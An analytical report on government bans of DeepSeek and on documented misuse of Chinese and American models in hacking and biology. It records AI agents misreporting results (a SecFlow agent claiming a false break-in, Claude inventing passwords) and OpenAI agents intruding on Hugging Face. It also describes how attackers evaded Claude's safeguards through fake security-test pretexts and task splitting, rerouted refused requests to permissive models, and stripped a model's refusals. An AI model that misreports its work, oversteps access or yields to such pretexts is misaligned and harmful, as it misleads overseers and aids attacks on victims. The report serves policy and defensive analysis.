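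South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) announced an investigation into DeepSeek on 7 February 2025, and new downloads of the app stopped ten days later. According to The Express Tribune, DeepSeek had acknowledged overlooking some local requirements. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* describes the withdrawal as voluntary and adds that investigators had detected the app silently contacting servers owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

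The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had transferred South Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their permission, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports. Volcano Engine, a ByteDance business, had received details of users' devices and networks and the prompts they typed. DeepSeek said it had sent the information to improve the user experience and had blocked the transfer of prompts since 10 April.

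The regulator told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. This was a recommendation, but Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains that it would count as an official order if DeepSeek accepted it within ten days. The app returned to South Korean stores on 28 April. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* dates the end of the case to 27 November 2025. The South Korean restriction is the only one of the main restrictions that clearly ended, and it ended after DeepSeek had changed some of its practices.

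Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google in June 2025 to remove DeepSeek's app from their German stores, because the company had not shown that it protected users' data in China to EU standards. Apple and Google had to consider the request but could decide whether to comply.

### Bans on government devices

Taiwan's digital ministry and the governor of Texas both acted against DeepSeek on 31 January 2025, and both were worried about data leaving government systems. Australia's federal ban followed on 4 February. The Australian Government's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists the ban as Direction 001-2025, which requires federal bodies to prevent the use of DeepSeek's products and remove any they find. Stephanie Foster, head of the Home Affairs department, called the risk "unacceptable", according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government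 devices*.

South Australia adopted its own ban a day later and gave Foster's reasons almost word for word. Its *SACSF Ruling 4* refers to DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the exposure of that data to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". Belgium's minister described the Belgian ban as preventive and pointed to similar restrictions elsewhere (Digital Policy Alert, *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted circular banning the use of DeepSeek*). Some governments were following others rather than reaching their own conclusions from new evidence, so the number of bans is weaker evidence than it seems.

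The Australian ban remains in place, and Global Trade Alert's *Australia* shows no revocation date. In October 2025 Foster issued a broader direction that created a standing list of forbidden products. Cyber Daily quotes the reason as "threats of foreign interference, espionage and sabotage". The risk of sabotage would be a reason to avoid a product even if it sent no data abroad. But that direction covered risky technology in general, and the reasons for the DeepSeek ban itself were data and foreign control.

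### How American restrictions came to cover the model

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in February 2025, just after code linked to China Mobile was discovered on DeepSeek's website. National News Desk's *Lawmakers push to ban DeepSeek on government devices, mirroring TikTok concerns* quotes Gottheimer calling the situation "a five-alarm national security fire". ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices* reports that the sponsors cited concerns about surveillance and misinformation.

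U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) covers "the DeepSeek application" and its successors. The bill would require officials to write rules for removing the app from federal agencies' equipment, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. PolicySoup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* shows that the bill has not made it out of committee.

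In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published a longer case against DeepSeek. It alleged that the company sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, slants its answers to suit the Communist Party, probably copied American models, and apparently used restricted Nvidia chips. CyberScoop quotes the committee's conclusion that the app and website are "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". The allegations about copying and chips concern how DeepSeek built its models, so keeping the app off civil servants' phones would not address them.

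Congress eventually restricted the model through the annual defence act, which the president signed on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, gave the Pentagon 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to remove "any artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. Contractors may not use such AI on Pentagon contracts. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations and critical functions.

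Two law firms described this provision as broader than it is. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) presents it as a ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* also treats all companies based in those countries as covered. The text puts such companies in a separate category, but it only requires the Secretary to "consider" guidance against their AI. The section would require Pentagon contractors to stop using that AI, including Alibaba's Qwen, only if the Secretary issued the guidance.

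The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products at once and to remove the ones they had (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It excludes national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. DHS cited the risk to sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, noted that the news came a couple of days after DeepSeek released a new model. The timing was probably a coincidence, since DHS had dated the order 24 July.

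Neither measure names any other Chinese developer. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants a No Adversarial AI Act that would keep all models from "foreign adversary" countries out of federal systems. The act still had not passed when he welcomed the DHS order in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Drafts of the next defence act also cover AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

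### Was the worry about data justified?

The case for a device ban holds only if the app sends data to China, the Chinese state can get that data, the data is worth having, and a ban would keep it from reaching China.

There is no real dispute that DeepSeek stores users' information in China, since the company says so in its own privacy policy. The findings of South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, are stronger evidence because they show that the company did more with people's prompts than it had told them. But they do not show spying. The PIPC pointed out that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, and objected that DeepSeek had not informed users or asked their permission.

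China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also gives the state a strong legal basis for demanding the data, because it requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Other governments can demand data from companies too, but Australia was concerned about "extrajudicial" orders, which a company could not contest before an independent court. In their public reasons for the bans, governments cited no case in which Chinese officials had obtained someone's chats from DeepSeek. The bans were precautions against something Beijing could do, and an outsider would find it very hard to learn whether it had.

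The data's value depends on the user. A draft negotiating position pasted in by an official is far more useful to an intelligence service than a student's questions about chemistry homework, and many officials' questions together could reveal what a ministry is working on. This is a good reason to treat government devices differently from everyone else's.

The data could also reach people other than the Chinese state. The database that Wiz found open to the internet in January 2025 held more than a million log entries, and DeepSeek secured it only after Wiz contacted the company. DeepSeek was young, had grown very quickly, and was handling sensitive data carelessly. That carelessness might have justified keeping its products off government systems even if the company had not been Chinese.

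A device ban should stop most leaks from work computers with little inconvenience, since officials can use other chatbots. But it does not control what officials type into their own phones at home. South Australia asks its agencies to assess the risk from DeepSeek on personal devices that staff use for work, and Victoria tells public bodies to review their rules on such devices. Software from an outside supplier could also send prompts to DeepSeek without the official knowing. The DHS order closes this gap by covering third-party products.

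The argument for a ban is sound for officials, although it rests on what China could do with the data. It is much weaker for the general public. People in Australia and the United States could still use the app at home, and Italy's order, which was meant to protect everyone, left the website open to those who already had accounts.

### What happens when the weights run elsewhere

If a government agency runs R1 on its own isolated server, no prompts reach DeepSeek, so the main reason for the bans no longer applies.

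Whether a ban still applies depends on its wording. Italy's order would not apply, since DeepSeek would not be processing any data. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act probably would not apply either, because the agency would have the weights but not the app. Australia's federal direction covers "products, applications and web services", and officials could disagree about whether a file of weights is a product.

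The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* bans DeepSeek's products in the state's public bodies but exempts open-source language models that run locally on a government system with suitable precautions. The exemption also requires that "the entire codebase is available for inspection". R1 may not meet this condition, because DeepSeek published the model's weights, which are not readable code, and withheld the training data. An official could refuse R1 on this ground or decide that published weights are open enough.

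The Pentagon provision applies to any AI that DeepSeek developed, so it covers R1 even on an isolated server. Banning it there needs a different justification, and there are some reasonable ones. An agent built on R1 is easy to hijack wherever it runs, R1's political slant is in the weights, and nobody can rule out a backdoor. A defence ministry is also the customer an adversary would most want to sabotage.

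But these reasons do not explain why Congress singled out DeepSeek. In Booz Allen's tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote far more vulnerable code when the customer was a US government agency, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's code got only slightly worse. If the worry is insecure code, the rule should be stricter on Qwen than on DeepSeek, but it removes DeepSeek and leaves Qwen to the Secretary's discretion. Naming one company made sense when the concern was a popular app with servers in China, but it makes less sense for model weights, which several Chinese developers now publish.

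Enforcement is also harder. An administrator can search a phone for an app or block a website, but renamed weights inside a supplier's product are much harder to spot. The DHS wording about products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" seems to cover these, and might cover the distilled models, which began as Qwen or Llama. It is less clear how to treat a model that another company trained partly on R1's answers, as DeepSeek's licence allows. An agency would often have to rely on its suppliers to tell it what a model was built from, and they may not know.

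### Chinese models in American companies

The bans did not noticeably slow the spread of the weights. In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. Part of that growth reflects a low starting point, because few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before R1. Downloads are also a poor count of users, because one engineer may download the same model 20 times and a single copy may serve millions of customers.

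By 2026 the growth extended well beyond DeepSeek. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, examined how China's open models support its industry. According to The News International's *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, the commission found that models from Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax dominated the usage rankings on Hugging Face and on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models. The commission attributed this to their lower cost. It also argued that China's wide use of AI in factories and logistics produces data that help improve the models.

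The fullest account of American companies' use of Chinese models came on 20 November 2026, when Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they called the trend alarming and took Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as their examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives many of the details:

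| Company | Chinese models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| Anysphere | a Moonshot base model | Composer 2, the main in-house model in Cursor |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | deployments that each cost at least $5,000 to run |

According to the committees, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. The best American open model came tenth in the latest ranking they had reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes one aim of the inquiry as finding out whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, and these figures suggest that they often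 do.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the chairmen also conceded that users' data are much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs the models on American machines, a case the early bans had not needed to consider. Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, and both Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer. The main argument of 2025 largely no longer applies to companies like these.

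The chairmen put more weight on the risk of dependence, which they illustrate by comparison with Huawei. Small American carriers bought equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Committee on Homeland Security warns in the foreword that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

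DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Rural phone companies could not replace their radio masts that quickly. New licence terms would not take away R1 either, because DeepSeek released it under a licence that lets anyone keep using it. But a company that relies on a steady supply of better Chinese models would fall behind competitors with newer ones if that supply stopped, even though it could keep its old model.

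Anysphere better illustrates the chairmen's concern about hidden origins. The public learned that its Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified it. Until then, customers who wanted to avoid Chinese models could not have known they were using one. The committees propose a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other parts in a product. Any ban that covers weights would need something like this to work, and it would also help companies that want to test what they are using.

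Part of the committees' case is about fair competition rather than safety. They cite an advisory of 8 September 2026 by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which concluded that six leading Chinese developers had copied American models on an industrial scale by training on the American models' outputs. Such copying may justify penalties, but it does not make a model more dangerous to the company that runs it.

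Their proposed ban is broader than the existing ones. It would keep all Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. These are only recommendations. Under them, private companies such as Airbnb could still use Qwen for customer support.

The committees' reasons include missing safeguards, which hardly featured in the bans of 2025. The committees report that the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% after someone spent an estimated $4,400 on removing its safeguards, and they warn that the model can build working cyberattacks. A ban on official use would protect an agency from its own choice of model, but it is a poor answer to this danger because a criminal can download the same weights and attack the agency from outside. The committees'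 proposals to share information about threats and strengthen defences are more relevant because they would help whichever model the attacker used.

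## Misuse that has been documented

Criminals can download the weights of Chinese models as easily as companies can, and by December 2026 investigators had found several hackers using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In most of these cases the attacker clearly used a model, but whether they needed it is much less clear. The largest cases on record involve American models, partly because American companies monitor their users and publish what they find.

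### What counts as evidence

To judge a reported case, one needs to know four things:

1. which model the attacker used
2. what the model did
3. what harm the victims suffered
4. how much of this the attacker could have done without the model

Hackers' logs and settings often name a model, but the name may be wrong. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Xanthorox, which its sellers marketed to criminals as an independent model although it relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of passing some coding-tool users' requests to Claude without telling them, and of collecting Claude's answers as training data. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, but if the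 accusation is true, a log that names DeepSeek does not prove that a DeepSeek model wrote the answers.

Investigators sometimes find signs of AI use but cannot identify the model. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses a spying group, probably Chinese, that the security company Bitdefender calls SilkParasite. The group had built seven families of malware, and leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys suggested that AI had helped write them. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which a China-aligned group left a model's replies to its prompts inside a malicious script. The traces do not show whether the model in either case was Chinese or American, so neither case can be counted as misuse of DeepSeek.

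The model's own contribution is even harder to establish. Nobody can run a controlled uplift trial on a real attack, so investigators rely on indirect signs, such as whether the attacker already had the necessary skills and whether ordinary hacking tools do the same job. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) concludes that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of 2026 added to established methods instead of replacing them. That may be changing. Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen no "breakthrough capabilities" among state-backed hackers in late 2025, but its May 2026 update described a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026).

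### Malware that asked Qwen for instructions

The malware in KELA's January 2025 warning came from the firm's own test of R1, so it does not count as misuse. A real case involving Alibaba's Qwen followed in July 2025. On 10 July, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies. The senders used hijacked accounts and posed as ministry officials, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attachment contained a program CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, calls it the first known malware to query language models as part of an attack.

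The LAMEHUG malware carried descriptions of tasks instead of the commands that most malware carries. It sent these descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model, which turned them into commands the malware could run on the victim's computer to survey it and steal data. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that the requests went through Hugging Face's hosted service, so the attackers did not run the model themselves.

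The model's identity is almost certain because the malware had to specify which model to use. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian state. It is less clear what, if anything, the attackers stole.

Qwen probably contributed little. Malware has been able to survey computers and copy files for decades, and a state hacking group would hardly need help with the commands. The attackers may have used Qwen to keep those commands out of the malware file, where antivirus software could find them. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects a similar motive behind HONESTCUE, malware from September 2025 that requested code from Google's closed model Gemini. The technique therefore works with closed models too, but in both cases the company that hosts the model can block the malware's access.

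### One operator and a DeepSeek agent

On 30 July 2026, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 published the most detailed account so far of an attacker using DeepSeek. The attacker, a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai, targeted whatever looked vulnerable. They had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model use a computer and receive instructions through Telegram.

Unit 42 recovered the log of one session, from 7 May, in which the agent went through two rounds of attack:

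1. It chose a published flaw in a program for building AI workflows, downloaded attack code that someone else had put online, and found 84 installations of the program. It identified one vulnerable version, but the settings there blocked the attack.
2. It decided that this program was not worth more effort, compared how widely people used ten families of products, and picked another workflow program with a more promising flaw.
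3. A search turned up 25,209 installations of the second program in China. The agent took a sample of about 100, probed roughly 40 of them and found three vulnerable versions.
4. The attack required a web form that anyone could use without logging in. The agent found forms on one of the three systems, but they all required a login. It scanned more than 50 other systems without finding an open form, and the log ends there.

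The operator also attacked other systems by hand, using conventional methods, and had more success:

| Who attacked | Targets | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|
| The DeepSeek agent | two workflow programs | no break-in |
| The operator | a remote-access product | data taken from three organisations |
| The operator | online notebooks for programmers | commands run on 11 systems |
| The operator | nine web servers and three VPN systems | no confirmed break-in |

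The widely quoted figure of more than 460 targets covers both kinds of attack. Unit 42 confirmed success against 14 of them (about 3%), all through manual work. The true number may be higher because the operator had deleted a list of further targets.

News coverage of the case tended to blur this division. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from UT Austin RSOC, a security centre for Texan institutions, notes that the agent compromised nothing. But it counts only the three organisations that lost data as victims, leaving out the 11 systems on which the operator ran commands. It also says the operator sent one instruction and walked away, whereas Unit 42 reported only that it could not recover any instructions after the first.

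Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against such attacks, draws more alarming conclusions than its evidence supports. It credits the agent with "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", but the agent considered 84 installations of one program and about 100 of the other. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 31 hours to check them all, and an ordinary scanning program would be far quicker.

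Unit 42 also thinks the agent failed narrowly, because systems with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. But the agent looked for such systems and found none, so its failure was not just bad luck with a single target. A better reason for concern is that the operator broke in by hand using other flaws, and an agent that had chosen those flaws might have succeeded too.

DeepSeek may have helped with the manual attacks indirectly. The operator ran a news service that used DeepSeek to pick out newly published flaws worth exploiting. The service could have alerted them to the flaws they used, though Unit 42 does not establish that it did.

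### Had Western models refused?

OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked at least some of the operator's requests because they broke OpenAI's rules. It also said that, before Unit 42 shared its findings, it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the operator.

The operator barely used Claude, so there is no sign that it refused anything. Their history with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, held ten entries: connection tests, model checks and one request to install software.

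It is harder to tell what the operator did with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, because its chat logs are missing. The operator had given Codex full access to folders of attack code. Unit 42 noticed a link between those folders and the attacks that succeeded, but could not verify that Codex had done any work there. UT Austin RSOC therefore overstates the evidence when it says the operator used neither American tool for attacks. If Codex did help, an American model contributed more to the actual harm than DeepSeek's agent did.

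Unit 42 infers that the refusals probably led the operator to choose DeepSeek as the most permissive model available. This is plausible, but convenience may also have mattered, because the operator could connect to DeepSeek directly but reached the American tools through a third-party proxy.

The operator connected directly to DeepSeek's own hosted service, so this campaign did not need downloadable weights, and DeepSeek was in a position to notice the activity. Unit 42 does not mention DeepSeek taking any step like the one OpenAI took.

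### Campaigns that combined several models

The security company Hunt.io documented much clearer damage in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026). In June 2026 its researchers found an open directory on a server in Hong Kong with 2,431 files, including stolen data, attack scripts and the operators' logs. The operators had broken into a Thai government system that held employees' names and national ID numbers, an Afghan government site where citizens file complaints, and the systems of two Taiwanese companies. In the United States, the fourth country counted in the article's full headline, Hunt.io found only reconnaissance and unfinished copies of two local governments' web pages.

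According to Hunt.io, DeepSeek V4 Pro did the reasoning, which included writing scripts and revising failed attacks, while Claude Code carried out the steps. Hunt.io calls this a "two-model split", which may be misleading because Claude Code is a program that users can connect to other companies' models, so Claude itself may have played no part. Claude may also have been involved without the operators' knowledge, if DeepSeek was already passing requests from Claude Code users to Claude. Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek cover 14 days in July, a few weeks after these logs, so they don't show whether that was happening at the time.

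The harm in this case is real and the AI's involvement is well documented, but how much the AI contributed is unknown. The operators used standard break-in methods and had their own custom malware, so they were not beginners. They probably worked faster with the models than they would have without them, but Hunt.io had no record of the same people working without AI for comparison.

A separate campaign, which Hunt.io reported in September, makes it even harder to assign responsibility to one model. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes a program called SecFlow that divided an attack into tasks and gave them to AI agents. The operator could run the agents on Claude, Qwen or DeepSeek without changing anything else. In the worst confirmed break-in, the operator obtained 822 account records and some health documents from the government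 of Fengtai, a district of Beijing.

The AI organised the work, but the break-ins still relied on conventional scripts, public attack code and leaked passwords. One agent also reported a successful attack that had not happened, and later agents kept building on that false report even though more than 27 follow-up tests had failed.

An operator who can swap models so easily can send DeepSeek the requests that Claude refuses and use Claude for the tasks that DeepSeek does badly. Safeguards on one company's model may still slow the operator down, but they protect victims much less than they would if the operator had no other model to use.

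### Did AI double the attacks by Chinese state hackers?

In August 2026 the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 said that groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malware. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports the claim and three examples. A group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write attack code. Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. Huapi used a Chinese model, "likely DeepSeek", against a Taiwanese company's email system.

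TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs from the hackers, so there is good reason to believe that some of these groups use DeepSeek, although TeamT5's researchers acknowledged that they could not always identify the model. Charles Li, the company's chief analyst, attributed DeepSeek's popularity to its ability and its "very low cyber guardrails". The researchers also mentioned its low running costs. They had yet to see an attack with the more powerful Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers, so price may matter as much as safeguards.

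The doubling is much harder to assess because the story does not give the two periods TeamT5 compared, the number of attacks in each, or what counted as one attack. If a single scan of 1,000 addresses counts as 1,000 attacks, automation could multiply the total without adding any victims. TeamT5 might also have found more attacks because it had got better at detecting them or had obtained the hackers' logs.

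Even a careful count would not prove that AI caused the increase, because hacking was growing anyway. Recorded Future identified 215 software flaws that attackers were exploiting in the first half of 2026, up 34% from 161 a year earlier. This measure differs from TeamT5's, but it suggests that some growth would have occurred without DeepSeek.

A comparison with groups that did not adopt AI would help test TeamT5's claim. Suppose, hypothetically, that the groups using AI went from 20 attacks a month to 42, while similar groups without it went from 20 to 36. The groups using AI would have more than doubled their attacks, but AI would explain only about six of the 22 additional attacks a month. TeamT5's claim may be right, but for now it is an expert's estimate without a calculation to support it.

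The same story contains evidence that attackers do not need DeepSeek. TeamT5 found another group using Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network. CyCraft, another security firm, found that a small Chinese business selling hacking tools had consulted ChatGPT while working to decrypt a victim's Signal messages.

### The same crimes with closed models

The best-documented campaign of this kind used a closed American model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations in September 2025 and broke into a handful of them. The hackers got Claude to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

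Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing an attack and carrying it out, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Claude also invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

The percentage measures labour, and the uplift could be much smaller, because a state-sponsored group could presumably have hired people to do the same work, and it relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, so it may have missed work the hackers did elsewhere. Still, Claude carried out successful break-ins, which the DeepSeek agent in Zhuhai did not.

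Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes operations far larger than any public case involving DeepSeek. A Russian-speaking espionage group used Claude while targeting more than 20 organisations, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Criminals connected with the ShinyHunters collective broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

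Claude's stronger safeguards did not prevent these crimes. Hackers got past them by pretending to run a legitimate security test in the 2025 campaign, in TeamT5's case and in an attack on a Thai organisation that TrendAI describes. The safeguards still helped afterwards, because Anthropic could detect the activity, ban the accounts and warn victims. It could not have done so if the hackers had been running their own copies of a model.

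The table grades the main hacking cases by the four questions.

| Case | Model | Evidence of what it did | Confirmed harm | Model's own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Qwen | strong | unclear | probably small |
| Operator in Zhuhai, 2026 | DeepSeek | strong | 14 successful attacks, all by hand | no break-in of its own |
| Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, 2026 | DeepSeek, according to the logs | fairly strong | theft of government and company data | real but unmeasured |
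| SecFlow campaign, 2026 | Claude, Qwen or DeepSeek | good for the system, weak for each model | theft of government and health data | mainly organising the work |
| TeamT5's three groups, 2026 | DeepSeek in two, probably in the third | partial | not established | unmeasured |
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Claude | strong | a handful of break-ins | most of the labour |

Defenders have also used Chinese models. Baptista and Chen also report that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's intruding agents. No user had asked those agents to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in was not misuse in the ordinary sense. Recorded Future took the incident as proof that agents can find flaws and turn them into working attacks with little human help.

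### Biological, chemical and mass-casualty plots

As of early December 2026, no biological, chemical or other mass-casualty plot involving DeepSeek is on public record.

The closest thing to a documented case of biological misuse comes from Anthropic's September report, which described five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. It believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence about its own platform.

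Claude's contribution varied considerably. One researcher spent weeks using it to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters had blocked such work on its stronger models, and the company estimates that the weaker ones gave limited, mostly clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and Anthropic's filter let most of that work through because the company had built it to stop novices from making known weapons.

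By the four-part standard, these cases identify the model and describe what it did, but they show no harm or plot. They also show how hard it is to classify biological misuse. The same experiment can help people make a vaccine or a more dangerous virus, and a scientist with bad intentions has no reason to mention them.

One of the five cases has a possible connection to open models. It involved a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI, including virologists at civilian and military institutions. In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a funding application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators then found that the platform's developer had added a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. The developer later routed biology questions to other, more permissive models.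 Anthropic does not name any of these models, so they may have been Chinese open-weight models or American closed ones. The case is good evidence that people will look for another model when one refuses them, but it is not evidence about DeepSeek in particular.

The most serious weapons case in the report also involved Claude, although the weapons were conventional. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

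### Who can see misuse

It would be a mistake to conclude from these cases that criminals prefer Claude to DeepSeek. The number of known cases depends on how many there are and on how likely someone is to notice and publish each one:

known cases = actual cases × chance of discovery and publication

Misuse of downloaded models is harder to discover than misuse of hosted ones, because a company that hosts a model can search its customers' conversations, and nobody can do that for a copy on a private machine. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals misused a hosted model 100 times and downloaded models 300 times. If investigators discovered one in four of the first group and one in 50 of the second, the public would hear of 25 cases with the hosted model and six with downloaded ones.

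The known DeepSeek cases came to light mostly through carelessness. In Zhuhai, the agent itself exposed the attack scripts, target lists and access keys by starting a file server in the operator's home directory. Open directories also led Hunt.io to the two campaigns it found. More careful attackers leave fewer such traces, so the record probably overrepresents careless ones, and DeepSeek's poor results in Zhuhai may not be typical.

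None of these cases shows that an attacker ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek. LAMEHUG reached Qwen through Hugging Face, and the operator in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's own service. SecFlow's settings listed that service too, alongside the operator's private relays. Attackers may find a cheap hosted service more convenient than running a very large model themselves, or those who run their own copies may not get caught. The evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the answer matters a great deal for judging the risk of publishing weights.

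Outsiders occasionally learn of such misuse. Anthropic investigated a defence researcher in China who was using Claude to write software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, with targets in Taiwan as the default scenario. The researcher had also connected the software to a model they were running on an internal network. Anthropic learned about that model only because the researcher was using Claude as well. In another case, engineers asked DeepSeek for help with a Chinese police force's case management system, which included a tool for comparing people's movements with police records. Anthropic could see their requests only because DeepSeek had passed them on to Claude.

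A company that hosts a model may not notice misuse either. Some customers have agreements that the provider will keep no data, and the biology platform used such a service to hide its users' requests. Its operator was back within days of Anthropic's ban. A host may also choose not to look for misuse, or not to publish what it finds. The public did not learn of any of these cases from a DeepSeek report, and the company did not respond when Bloomberg asked about TeamT5's findings.

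The investigators' interests shape the record too. TeamT5 is in Taiwan, a frequent target of Chinese hackers, and American security firms earn money and attention from exposing foreign spies. Few people investigate which model wrote a fraudulent email, so ordinary scams that use DeepSeek could be common and still be almost absent from the public record.

Hidden use is a much weaker explanation for the absence of mass-casualty attacks. An attack that killed many people would come to light whichever model the attackers had used, and investigators would probably search their computers. The lack of any such case is therefore fairly good evidence that no one has carried out a successful attack with DeepSeek's help. It is much weaker evidence that no one has started planning one, because someone who asked a private copy of R1 about a pathogen and then gave up might never be noticed.
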